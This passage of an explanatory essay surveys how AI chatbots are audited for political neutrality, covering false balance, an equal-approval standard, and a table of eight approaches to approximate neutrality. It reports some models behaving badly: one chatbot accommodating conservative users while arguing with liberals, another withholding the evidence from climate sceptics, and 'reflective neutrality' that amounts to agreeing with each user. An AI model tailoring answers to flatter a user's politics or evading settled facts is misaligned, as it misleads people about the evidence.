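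Tests with scripted users can also reveal habitual disagreement on questions of value, because a contrarian model's answers would move away from each user's view. Grok 4.3 argued with strongly liberal users about abortion but accommodated conservatives, which looks more like a political lean than a general habit of disagreeing. OpenAI's test guards to some extent against both excessive agreement and excessive disagreement, since it penalises a model for amplifying a user's view and for dismissing it.

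The other risk is false balance, where an answer gives equal space to both sides of a settled question and so misleads the reader about the evidence. Timoneda's audit deals with this by setting the target at the middle of the scale for abortion and Catalan independence, and at one end for climate change and Nazism. This requires a judgment about which questions are settled, which Timoneda made before collecting the data, citing sources such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the Nuremberg judgments. Gemma failed more subtly on climate change. Its answers matched the science whenever they took a position, but only 52–58% of its answers to sceptics took one, so sceptics were the least likely to hear the evidence even though they were the most likely to be wrong.

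Equal approval, the standard behind PARETO, doesn't solve this problem. Stray and colleagues restrict it to questions of value, such as whether to support a carbon tax. They suspect that it would also push answers towards accuracy, because people object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they haven't tested this. They also discuss a rule for deciding which positions deserve space. If an answer has room for *k* positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population should have its view represented, so with room for four positions the threshold is a quarter. The rule depends only on how many people hold a view, so a popular false belief would qualify.

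Many political questions, such as gun control, mix facts and values. Whether a particular law reduces deaths is a factual question, even if the evidence is uncertain, but how much weight to give a right to own guns is a question of values. A chatbot could give everyone the same account of the evidence and then explain how each side weighs it. This might give both people who want the correct answer and people who want both sides most of what they asked for.

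### If full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no test could certify a model as completely neutral. A commitment to neutrality already favours some values, such as tolerance, over others. The political centre is itself a position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is stronger. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because people with opinions produce and select the training data, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

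The argument rules out perfection without making all answers equally biased, and Fisher and colleagues themselves say that neutrality comes in degrees. They propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Approximation | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Frustrating, and may withhold useful information |
| Avoidance | Related facts that don't address the question | Confusing, and may hint at a view |
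| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable viewpoints | Long answers and a risk of false balance |
| Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label | The slant can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | Much the same answer as every other user | Less control for the user |
| Reflective neutrality | A model that shares the user's leaning | Unequal treatment of viewpoints |
| System transparency | A model with a disclosed leaning | Unequal treatment of viewpoints |
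| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | Less clarity and safety |

PARETO's balanced answers are a form of reasonable pluralism, and scripted-user audits measure how far a system is from uniform neutrality. Fisher and colleagues rate reflective neutrality well for usefulness and user control but poorly for safety and fairness, and it is close to what most researchers would call political sycophancy. Two developers could therefore both describe their chatbots as approximately neutral even if one chatbot gives everybody the same answer and the other agrees with each user.

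Uniform neutrality is the closest match for someone who wants an answer that doesn't depend on her opinions, but it isn't enough by itself, because a chatbot could give everyone the same one-sided answer. Neutrality through diversity would offer her chatbots with other leanings, but she would benefit only if she used more than one. In the experiments on choosing models and fact-checkers, many people picked the one closest to their own politics.
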